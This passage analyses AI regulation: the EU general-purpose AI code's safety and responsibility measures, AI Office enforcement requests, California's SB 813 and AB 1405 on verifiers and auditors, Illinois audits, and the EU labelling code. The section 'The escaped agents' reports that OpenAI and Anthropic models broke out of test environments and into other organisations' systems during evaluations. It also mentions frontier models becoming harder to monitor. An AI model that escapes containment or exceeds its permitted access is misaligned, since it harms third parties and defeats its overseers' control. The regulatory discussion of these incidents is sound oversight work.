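If the developer sends nothing, the supplier can complain. Article 89 of the Act gives downstream providers the right to report a suspected infringement by a model provider, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a dedicated, confidential channel for this. Mondaq explains that a complaint does not settle the matter by itself but can give the AI Office grounds to open an inquiry. Confidentiality matters to a small firm that depends on the developer for its product, but the AI Office may be unable to pursue a missing document without revealing who asked for it, at least when the model has few business customers. The channel covers only infringements of the Act, so the supplier cannot use it to obtain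 evaluation results that the Act does not require the developer to share with it.

### The safety chapter, step by step

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. It builds on the safety frameworks that companies promised in the Seoul commitments. A signatory's framework must state when the company will test a model during development, which safeguards each level of capability requires, and when the company expects to reach the next level. The company must finalize the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of doing so. It must reassess the framework every year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate.

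Next, the company identifies the model's systemic risks, including the four that the Code requires it to cover and any others it finds, and writes scenarios for each. For biological weapons, a scenario might describe a novice who uses the model to choose a pathogen, obtain materials and correct failed experiments.

The company then analyses each risk. It gathers evidence from outside the model, such as incident records, and runs evaluations that are at least "state-of-the-art", including open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour. It uses this evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a probability or a word such as "moderate". This flexibility is sensible where nobody has good data, but it makes different companies' estimates difficult to compare.

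The company's central decision is whether the risk is acceptable. It defines measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be above the model's present level. It must also leave a safety margin because, for example, its testers may not have elicited everything the model can do. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. But the company sets and justifies the tiers itself. In the terms of *From Principles to Rules*, the procedure is a detailed rule for applying a principle, that the risk must be acceptable. The company interprets that principle first, and the AI Office may challenge the interpretation later.

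To reduce a risk, the company can filter training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor its inputs and outputs, or release it gradually. These safeguards must withstand attempts to bypass them. The company must also protect the model from theft by particular attackers, including its own staff. This requirement doesn't apply if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download, because a thief would gain nothing by stealing it.

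The Code requires a company to have independent evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is about as safe as one the company has already assessed, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning where that exists, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not take legal action against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings for no more than 30 business days. CAISI's agreements are not known to contain such a limit on delays. The company writes its own criteria for choosing evaluators and may set different ones for the version with the fewest safeguards.

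All this goes into a model report, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model reaches the market. The company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. It must include all relevant evaluation results and at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, which can help readers notice if the scoring was too lenient. The AI Office can ask for more examples. The company normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models. Companies publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where necessary.

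The last step is to report serious incidents. A first report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These deadlines start only when a company learns that its model was involved. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. This staged procedure largely addresses the Frontier Model Forum's worry about hasty analysis, because a company may leave gaps in its first report if it acknowledges them.

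### Commitment 8: who inside the company is responsible

A procedure like this can fail because nobody in particular has to carry it out, or because the person who does wants the model released. Commitment 8 addresses both problems. Its first measure, 8.1, requires a signatory to define four responsibilities and assign them across the organisation. It then describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume to be sufficient:

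| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it in the presumed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to incidents | Executives such as the head of research or head of product |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners, check on them and conduct risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
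| Assurance | Tell the board whether the whole process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help "as appropriate" |

The head of product is an owner of risk, presumably because whoever can change the product should also answer for the harm it may cause. But that person also has the most to gain from a launch. The third role, the risk officer, compensates for this conflict of interest. Its holder "must not" also be responsible for the business activities that create the risk, which is unusually firm language for a measure full of phrases such as "as suitable" and "if available". Yet both executives may report to the same chief executive, and the measure doesn't give the risk officer a veto over release or specify who decides that a risk is acceptable. The company has to describe in its model report how it made the decision, so the AI Office can at least see whether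 anybody overruled the risk officer.

The White House Accord, signed more than a year later, has a similar structure. It is stricter about external auditors, which the code makes optional in many cases. But the Accord sets no standard for a company's controls, while the code requires signatories to base theirs on a risk assessment that the AI Office can demand to see.

Measure 8.2 requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Evaluators need the same chips as the teams that train and sell models, and if they have to wait for them, they may not finish their tests before the launch. Under Measure 8.3, the company must promote a healthy "risk culture". Suggested signs of this include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against employees who report risks to the authorities.

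In October 2026, fifteen months after the code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret this commitment. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1 "because the need for clarification is greatest here". It applies the usual methods of legal interpretation, looking at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the text. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that courts should read a provision so that it has a practical effect, and compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries. From this it derives priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

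These methods could settle some of the vague phrases. "As appropriate" might excuse a young company from hiring outside auditors, since proportionality favours lighter demands on small firms. It could hardly excuse a developer with thousands of employees from all independent checks, because the provision would then achieve nothing. The checklist also shows how a principle can become a rule without a change to the text. The code directs signatories to interpret it in line with AI Office guidance. Even if a report of this kind doesn't count as guidance, a company that departs from the checklist should expect to explain why.

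Companies outside the code may face some of this pressure too. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, compared the code's measures on responsibility with the frameworks of five developers, including Meta, which did not sign the code.

### Who signed, and what a signature buys

When the duties took effect in August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. No large Chinese developer was on the first list. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the scope of the Act.

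Kaplan's second complaint has some basis. The Act requires evaluations, for example, but its articles do not require outsiders to conduct them, whereas the code usually does. The code is voluntary because a company that thinks it too demanding can comply with the Act in another way. Meta's refusal to sign did not exempt it from the Act's duties. A company that does not sign must devise its own method of compliance and persuade the AI Office that it is adequate, and the Commission has said that such companies may receive more requests for information.

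According to CSET, companies that sign the code get a lighter administrative burden, more legal certainty and more trust. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But the code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office may still find that a company has broken the Act even if it kept all its commitments. An official European standard would give companies more protection, because it carries a presumption of conformity. The code's weaker protection leaves some power with the regulator, much as Schuett and colleagues recommended for standards that industry helps to draft.

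### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, providers had duties but the Commission could not punish breaches. During that time the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which the Commission describes as its "first tool of choice". On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. Under Article 101, fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. In serious cases the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

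The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in dealings with the office. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) both reported the requests on 26 August, so Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post published that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) mentions.

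Under the requests, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models, whom Virkkunen did not name, had to describe how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor models after release. She told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to all providers because it had been in close dialogue with some for months.

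Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that ignores one can expect a second, and a fine if it ignores that too. Virkkunen's questions closely follow the code's measures on security, external evaluation and monitoring, so a signatory with an up-to-date model report should have had most of the answers ready. If Meta received the letter, it would have had to explain its own system instead.

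#### The escaped agents

The harder test involves the OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into other organisations' systems during evaluations in 2026. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies told the Commission about the incidents before the public knew. Virkkunen convened the Act's panel of independent scientific experts, and in October the AI Office then sent both companies a request for information about the incidents. Such a request is a preliminary step and involves no accusation, although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called it an investigation.

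Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these events (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

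The argument is appealing because an attack harms its victim whether or not the model was on sale, but its legal basis is less certain. Article 2 says the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as deliberate testing outside a laboratory, which does not describe an agent escaping from a simulation. The Commission's position is stronger if a model involved was already on the market when the incident happened, because the duty to assess and reduce its systemic risks then applied regardless of the exclusion.

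The code partly avoids this difficulty. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, committing to manage risks and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development before release. That commitment may go further than the law, but the fines are for violating the Act. If the lawyers who doubt that the Act covers unreleased models are right, a signatory that mishandled one would have broken its commitment but might not be fined.

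In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a news report that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. As of early December 2026, it was not known to have made a formal finding against any model developer or fined one under the Act. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and its questions are specific enough that evasive answers would be noticeable. But nobody outside the Commission and the companies can yet say whether the requests have made a company change a safeguard.

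### Checking what companies declare

Uuk also summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about evaluation results and the computing power they use. They also want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

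The objection is largely correct. A company that follows the code chooses its tiers of risk, runs most of the tests, selects the outside evaluators and writes the report. The code gives the AI Office some ways to check this work, such as the random examples and the evaluators' own reports, but they help only if someone with the skill to run the tests reads them. The chairs had made the same point in July 2025. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and recommended that it recruit as Britain's AI Security Institute does, with higher pay and trips to California to approach candidates.

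The Commission has begun to build this capacity. It has the support of a panel of 60 independent experts, has appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as its lead scientific adviser, and has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, who may know which test results a company left out. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the technology site Heise, adds that the Commission is preparing secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models itself instead of relying on providers' accounts.

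The most important claim to verify is how much computing power a developer used to train a model, because the Act presumes that models above a certain threshold carry systemic risk. The developer calculates the figure itself and is supposed to notify the Commission when a model passes the threshold. A company that undercounted, by mistake or on purpose, could avoid writing a framework or a model report for that model, and the AI Office would have no documents in which to find the error.

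## California's laws on private verification bodies and AI auditors

A government that can't hire enough experts to check what developers declare can supervise private bodies that do the checking. California took a step in this direction on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", private bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules for their conduct. Neither law requires AI companies to let an outside party assess them, although Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry cannot be expected to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

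### Registered auditors and designated verifiers

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to be registered with California's Government Operations Agency. Such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A test of whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen may therefore fall outside AB 1405, unless another statute makes it necessary.

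Under the signed text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor registers by submitting its business details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard procedure that names the standards it applies. The agency does not have to test anyone's competence before issuing a registration number. The auditor must then assign competent people to the job, follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and keep its evidence for ten years. It may not examine its own work, or use anyone who had material responsibility for the audited matter at the company in the previous 12 months.

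The rules are looser about auditors' later employment. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The signed version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the company afterward still has a reason to be lenient.

The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it notice and a chance to correct the problem or object. It can also refer the case to the Attorney General. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they follow their profession's standards. The state's Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. An accounting firm is well placed to check whether a developer ran the tests its policy promised, but judging whether those tests could have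 revealed anything takes other expertise.

SB 813 creates an optional, more selective tier. According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), companies, universities and non-profit bodies can apply to become verifiers. Applicants must demonstrate their competence and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The Government Operations Agency writes the criteria, designates the verifiers, and sets the procedures for suspending or removing them for reasons such as false statements, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

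Several parties shape the standards that verifiers apply. Each verifier proposes its own methods, while the agency considers existing standards from governments, standards bodies, auditors and AI companies. The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Consumer groups and unions are not guaranteed a place and appear only on a longer list of parties that the agency consults "as appropriate". This difference is relevant to concerns about regulatory capture.

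SB 813 gave the agency until January 2028 to do all this. Nine days after signing the bill, Newsom shortened the timetable with an executive order. It calls for the verifiers' criteria by 1 May 2027 and key work on the auditors' register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

### What a company gains from an audit

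In 2025, the law firm Pillsbury described the first version of SB 813 as a plan for private bodies, designated by the Attorney General, to certify AI models and applications. In some civil lawsuits, a certified developer would have gained an affirmative defence, an argument that can defeat a claim even if the facts alleged are true.

Legislators then rebuilt the bill around a state commission, which was in the text by January 2026, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). By June, the bill called for a seven-member commission that would write two tiers of standards, one for compliance with state law and an advanced one for systems that went substantially further. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer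 Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The signed law contains neither the commission nor the two tiers.

The signed law also reduced the legal benefit of an audit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the company's audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) says the meaning of this wording is unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

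That reading is optimistic, because the clause does not require the audit to have gone well. Suppose the supplier of the clinic's booking assistant hires an auditor, who reports that the assistant offers patients with chest pain an appointment the following week. If the supplier does nothing and a patient dies, the family's lawyer will want to show the jury that report. SB 813 therefore gives a company a reason to commission an audit if it is confident in its product, but to avoid one if it has doubts.

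Deployers can take part on the same terms as developers. SB 813 refers throughout to AI systems as well as models, and its clause on lawsuits covers the "development, modification, or use" of either. A supplier may benefit more commercially than legally, since a clinic choosing between two AI assistants could prefer the one that an outsider has examined. AB 1405 would require the auditor to report any material gaps in its access, so the clinic could learn if the auditor had not looked inside the underlying model.

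But the clinic would have to ask for the report, because AB 1405 requires the auditor to give it only to the audited company. SB 813's verifiers must report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods, governance and funding. The public could learn how a verifier tests from these reports, but not who failed.

### Regulatory markets and lenient verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the theory behind private verification before these bills, in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but may choose which one. The government supervises the regulators and can withdraw the licence of any that fails to deliver the outcomes.

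For medical booking assistants, the government might set a maximum rate at which an assistant may mishandle emergencies. One private regulator might test each product with thousands of simulated patients, and another might monitor real conversations. If the second method worked as well at half the price, companies would switch to it, and the first regulator would have to improve. Officials would need to measure the results without having to invent the tests. This fits Schuett and colleagues' argument that regulators can judge a practice more easily than they can specify one.

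California has enacted only the supervision of private verifiers. Its law does not require anyone to hire one, and it sets no outcomes for verifiers to achieve. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, supported the June version of the bill because the state would set goals such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and accredited experts would verify that they were met. The signed law dropped the state's own standards, which could have expressed those goals.

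A market of this kind can also favour lenient verifiers, because companies choose and pay their own. SB 813 lets a verifier charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but forbids any payment that depends on the result. The company can still hire a different verifier the next year after an unwelcome finding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities likewise chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many top-rated securities then collapsed.

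In June 2026 Anthropic proposed funding evaluators with government money or a pooled fund, so that they would not depend financially on any one developer. It also wanted evaluators to publish their reviews of a developer's risk report, including where they disagreed, with few restrictions beyond protecting confidential information. Pooled money weakens an evaluator's incentive to please its client, but some of that incentive remains as long as the client picks the evaluator. The state could remove it by assigning evaluators itself. Published reviews would help customers and rival evaluators notice an evaluator that never finds anything wrong. California's law includes none of these measures and relies on conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of removal.

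The state can credibly threaten to remove a lenient verifier only if it can recognise one and manage without it. For many deployed applications, it can spot leniency from complaints. A booking assistant, for example, handles thousands of conversations, and users report its mistakes. Catastrophes involving frontier models would be rare, so a careless verifier could go years before one exposed it. Regulatory markets therefore suit deployers better than frontier developers, for whom people usually propose them, unless the state repeats some of the verifiers' tests itself.

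California may find it hard to lose a verifier at first, because there may be few others. Four business groups, including the Chamber of Commerce and the technology association TechNet, wrote in a letter opposing AB 1405 that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent". If the state starts with three verifiers, removing one would leave only two to do the work.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

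Illinois did roughly the opposite of California. Its law, SB 315, applies to developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a safety framework. From 2028 they must also hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The Assembly committee's analysis, written after the Illinois legislature had passed the bill, lists what the auditor receives and produces:

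- access to all the materials it reasonably needs;
- a finding on whether the developer has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce them;
- an account of its methods and of any conflicts of interest.

The Attorney General and the state's emergency management officials can see the reports, and developers must publish high-level summaries. Outsiders will therefore learn something about each developer every year. Neither California's laws nor the external audits promised in the White House Accord guarantee this.

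Illinois law is much less specific about who may be an auditor. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. California has rules for auditors but, unlike Illinois, does not require any frontier developer to hire one. A developer could sensibly use a California-designated verifier for its Illinois audit, although it is not required to.

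Like the Accord's external auditors, those in Illinois mainly check whether a developer followed its own plans. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would go further by requiring large frontier developers to retain a verifier, licensed by a federal centre, to assess the adequacy of their frameworks as well as their compliance. The centre could refer problems to the Attorney General and revoke a verifier's licence.

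California's legislature has considered requiring AI audits several times. An earlier version of SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, but the legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill. The Assembly committee found in July 2026 that no AI audit requirement had yet become law in California, and suggested that the main obstacle was the lack of rules for auditors. If so, AB 1405 and SB 813 have removed an argument against compulsory audits.

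The first such requirement came almost immediately. On 10 September Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). The requirement applies to the chatbot's operator, which may have built its product on another company's model.

California may next require frontier developers to use verifiers. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) presents the new laws as a response to, among other things, AI agents that defeated companies' security measures. It asked state agencies and outside experts to advise by 16 November on four possible changes to the law. Developers might have to accept a designated verifier on their premises, have a verifier check the safety documents they file, install an emergency shutdown ("kill switch") that a verifier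 tests, and report more kinds of incidents in which they lose control of a model. The first three would guarantee demand for verifiers' services. A permanent presence in a developer's offices would also let a verifier see problems that an annual visit would miss, but a verifier that had one large client and worked in its offices would find it harder to stay independent.

### Four ways to make companies comply

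Private verification is only one way to get companies to meet a standard. RAND's report on compliance models for AI security considers four options, which differ in what a company loses if it fails to meet the standard: enforced standards, authorisation for federal use, certification by an industry consortium, and self-regulation with closer government collaboration.

Under enforced standards, a company that violates them loses money or permission to operate. American electricity companies work under such a system. An industry body drafts reliability standards, a federal commission approves them, and violators face fines. This uses the industry's knowledge but leaves the final decision to the commission. Illinois comes closest to this option, except that each developer writes its own framework.

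If AI systems needed authorisation for federal use, a company that failed to get it would lose the federal government as a customer. Cloud companies already go through FedRAMP, a programme in which independent assessors examine a service's security before federal agencies use it. The government would need no new power over the whole industry, because it would only be deciding what to buy. But a developer that earns little from federal contracts could ignore the standard, and so could a small deployer with no public-sector customers.

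How well certification by a consortium works depends on whether its members can exclude anyone. The large payment card networks founded a council that writes security standards for businesses handling card data. The networks enforce these standards through contracts, and a shop that loses the right to take cards is in serious trouble. No group of AI developers has comparable power over its members, and gaining it would make the antitrust questions about joint standards more pressing.

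Self-regulation with closer collaboration is the least burdensome option for companies, and most of what the federal government does now, through pledges and testing agreements, takes this form. California's scheme is a hybrid in which the state approves the certifiers, as it might under enforced standards, but companies can choose whether to take part, as they can under self-regulation.

### Support and opposition

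OpenAI announced on the day of the signing that it supported both California bills, and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI gave up little by supporting the California laws, because they require nothing of it. OpenAI and Anthropic have also publicly supported Illinois's SB 315, and that support is better evidence that they accept outside scrutiny, because the law will bind them both. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in June by calling for mandatory third-party testing of frontier models, with the power to block a release. The Assembly committee listed neither company as a registered supporter of SB 813 in July, when the bill still included the commission.

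The opposition came mainly from trade associations. The Business Software Alliance said the bills would create a California-specific regime while national and international standards were still developing. TechNet had made a similar complaint about the June version, citing a proposal for verifiers in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. A company that sells in all three states might face three different definitions of best practice. SB 813 partly addresses this by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and to accept audits done for other purposes if they meet its requirements.

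Cost is a stronger objection for small firms. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), the Government Operations Agency estimated that the 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The signed law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If the estimate still held and fees covered the full cost, 50 registered auditors would each pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year and pass the expense on to their clients. The added expense would be minor for OpenAI, but the supplier of the booking assistant might go without an audit because of it.

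## The EU code on labelling AI-generated content

Pledges, testing agreements and the EU's code for general-purpose models deal mainly with developers. A second EU code, on AI-generated content, has one section for companies that supply generative AI systems and another for organisations that use them. It explains how each group can meet its duties under Article 50 of the AI Act, which aims to reduce deception and manipulation.

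### The duties in Article 50

Under EU law, the firm that sells the clinic its booking assistant is a provider because it supplies the system, even though another company trained the model. The clinic is the deployer. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) quotes the parts of Article 50 that it covers, which are the second and fourth duties below and the rule on timing.

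| Who | Duty under Article 50 |
|---|---|
| Provider | Ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system |
| Provider | Mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them |
| Deployer | Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric traits |
| Deployer | Disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest |

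People must receive the information clearly, and no later than their first contact with the system or the content.

The Act puts the first duty on providers, although a National Law Review article assigns it to deployers. The Commission's announcement, published by PubAffairs Bruxelles as *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, also puts it on providers. The supplier must therefore design the booking assistant so that patients know they are writing to software. The clinic has no such duty under Article 50. It also has nothing to label, because the assistant doesn't make deepfakes or publish articles.

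The AI Office appointed six independent experts to write the code. They held three rounds of consultation with more than 187 participants, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. One working group dealt with providers and the other with deployers. The Commission lists individual providers among the participants, but lists only associations for deployers. This is understandable, since almost any organisation can be a deployer, but a local newspaper could probably influence the text only through its trade body.

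### Marks that software can read

Under Section 1, a provider normally puts two marks on audio, images, video and text in files such as PDFs. The first is metadata stored in the file to record that AI generated or altered the content. The provider signs it digitally so that software can check who made the record and whether anyone has changed it. The second is a watermark in the content itself, such as changes to an image's pixels that software can detect but people can't see.

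Article 50 requires the marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Bontcheva and colleagues conclude that in most cases no single technique achieves all four. Metadata is easy to lose, because a screenshot copies the picture without it, but it has established standards that let different companies' software read it. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, takes the code to mean C2PA, an open standard for signed records of a file's origin. A watermark should survive screenshots, compression, cropping and even being filmed off a screen, but reading it generally takes a detector made for that watermark.

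One layer is enough in two cases. The first is text in a chat window or on a web page, which cannot carry metadata and so needs only a watermark. Text watermarks typically work by slightly changing how often a model chooses certain words, a pattern that can be detected only in longer passages. The code therefore exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, so most of the booking assistant's replies would need no mark. The second case is a physical product that mainly gives instructions and keeps its output inside the device, such as a machine that guides its operator through a repair. In future, a provider may also use a single technique if it can prove to the authorities that the technique meets the four requirements at least as well.

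Providers must also offer a detector, normally free, and make it public if the public may see the content. A user uploads a clip and learns whether that provider's system made or altered it, and whether the result is based on the metadata or the watermark. The provider must delete the clip afterwards. It may limit plain-text detection to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because text watermarks are less reliable. A teacher who trusted a false result might punish a pupil who wrote an essay without AI.

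A negative result from a provider's detector shows only that it did not find that provider's mark. A journalist with an unfamiliar clip may have to try many detectors, so signatories must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. For example, they could build a shared detector or add a public "signpost" to the content that shows which detector to use. Neither would help with a video from a tool whose provider ignores the law.

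The code sets no maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers test their marks against their own benchmarks and industry practice, so two companies could both report low error rates even if one's tests were much harder than the other's.

### Labels that people can see

Section 2 covers how deployers should label deepfakes. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic, so a cartoon dragon would not qualify.

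Deployers can use a free EU icon with the letters "AI", alone or with the word "generated" or "modified". The AI Office tested designs in several member states and found that people noticed and understood the icon better when it included a word. Deployers may use their own label if "AI" is its main element. A video must show the label at the beginning, after any interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals, because viewers may join late or see only a clip. Audio needs a spoken notice or a recognisable sound. For an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the label may go where it doesn't spoil the work, such as in the credits or beside the picture.

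For text, the duty covers only what a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The National Law Review article warns that the meaning of this phrase is uncertain and might include a fund manager's published outlook on the economy. The deployer need not label text that has gone through human review or editorial control if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. For example, a newspaper could publish an AI-drafted report on the council's budget without a label if an editor had checked it. A website that posted automatic summaries of council meetings without anyone reading them first would have to label them.

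Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must write a policy on who is responsible and how review works, but they don't have to record the review of each text. This saves work and protects editorial independence, but it also makes it hard for an authority to prove that nobody reviewed a particular article.

### One video, from the tool to the broadcaster

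Suppose a studio uses a video tool to make a realistic scene of a real harbour under water for a news programme about flooding. The tool's supplier built it on another company's model. The studio sells the scene to a broadcaster.

The model's developer has no marking duty here, because Article 50 applies to those who supply systems. The code only encourages the developer to build a watermark into the model. The tool's supplier must ensure that each video carries both marks, although it may rely on the developer's watermark and test results. The supplier's terms of use must also forbid customers from removing the metadata.

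The studio is the deployer and must label the scene, for instance with the "AI generated" icon in a corner of the picture. If the broadcaster's own staff had used the tool, the broadcaster would be the deployer. It would have to label the scene even if its editors had approved it, because the exception for editorial responsibility covers only text. It is less clear whether a broadcaster that only buys the scene must label it, since Article 50 places the duty on deployers of the system that generated the content. The code encourages the studio to work with the broadcaster to keep the label on screen.

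If the studio's editing software drops the metadata, the watermark should remain, so a broadcaster can still learn that AI made the scene by uploading it to the tool supplier's detector. If somebody has also removed the watermark, the detector may find nothing. The supplier might still recognise the scene from a fingerprint, a compact description of each output that it can compare with a suspicious clip, but the code makes fingerprints optional.

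The supplier has not necessarily broken the code in that case. Its marks must withstand ordinary processing and plausible attacks only as far as is technically feasible, and it is not responsible for customers who ignore its terms. The studio must still label the scene, because its duty does not depend on the marks. But if the studio doesn't disclose that the scene is AI-generated, the broadcaster could unknowingly present it as real. A contract that requires studios to declare AI-generated footage would give the broadcaster some protection.

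### From the first draft to the final code

The first draft appeared on 17 December 2025, the second in March 2026 and the final code on 10 June. CADE's *EU publishes first draft Code of Practice on transparency for AI-generated content*, the National Law Review article and the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) record the main changes:

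| Measure | December 2025 draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of marking | Several in every case | Two, or one in some cases |
| Fingerprints or logs of outputs | Where necessary | Optional |
| Detecting AI content that has lost its marks ("forensic detection") | Mandatory | Optional |
| Details of origin in the metadata, such as the system's name | Mandatory | Optional |
| A function in the tool that adds a visible label | Mandatory | Optional |
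| Watermarks built into models | Expected of model providers | Encouraged |
| Distinction between AI-generated and AI-assisted content | Part of the labelling scheme | Removed, though the icons can show "generated" or "modified" |

The Commission gave mostly general reasons for the March changes: more flexibility for signatories, a lighter burden on them and technical feasibility. The final code gives more specific reasons for two of the changes. It describes forensic detection as too immature to meet the Act's requirements, and it mentions the privacy risks and costs of fingerprints and logs and the difficulty of scaling them.

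The Commission also says that the code adds no duties to those in the Act. The final text uses "will" for measures it treats as necessary for compliance, and "encouraged" or "may" for the rest. Meta had complained that the code for model developers went beyond the law. This distinction makes the same complaint harder to justify for the labelling code.

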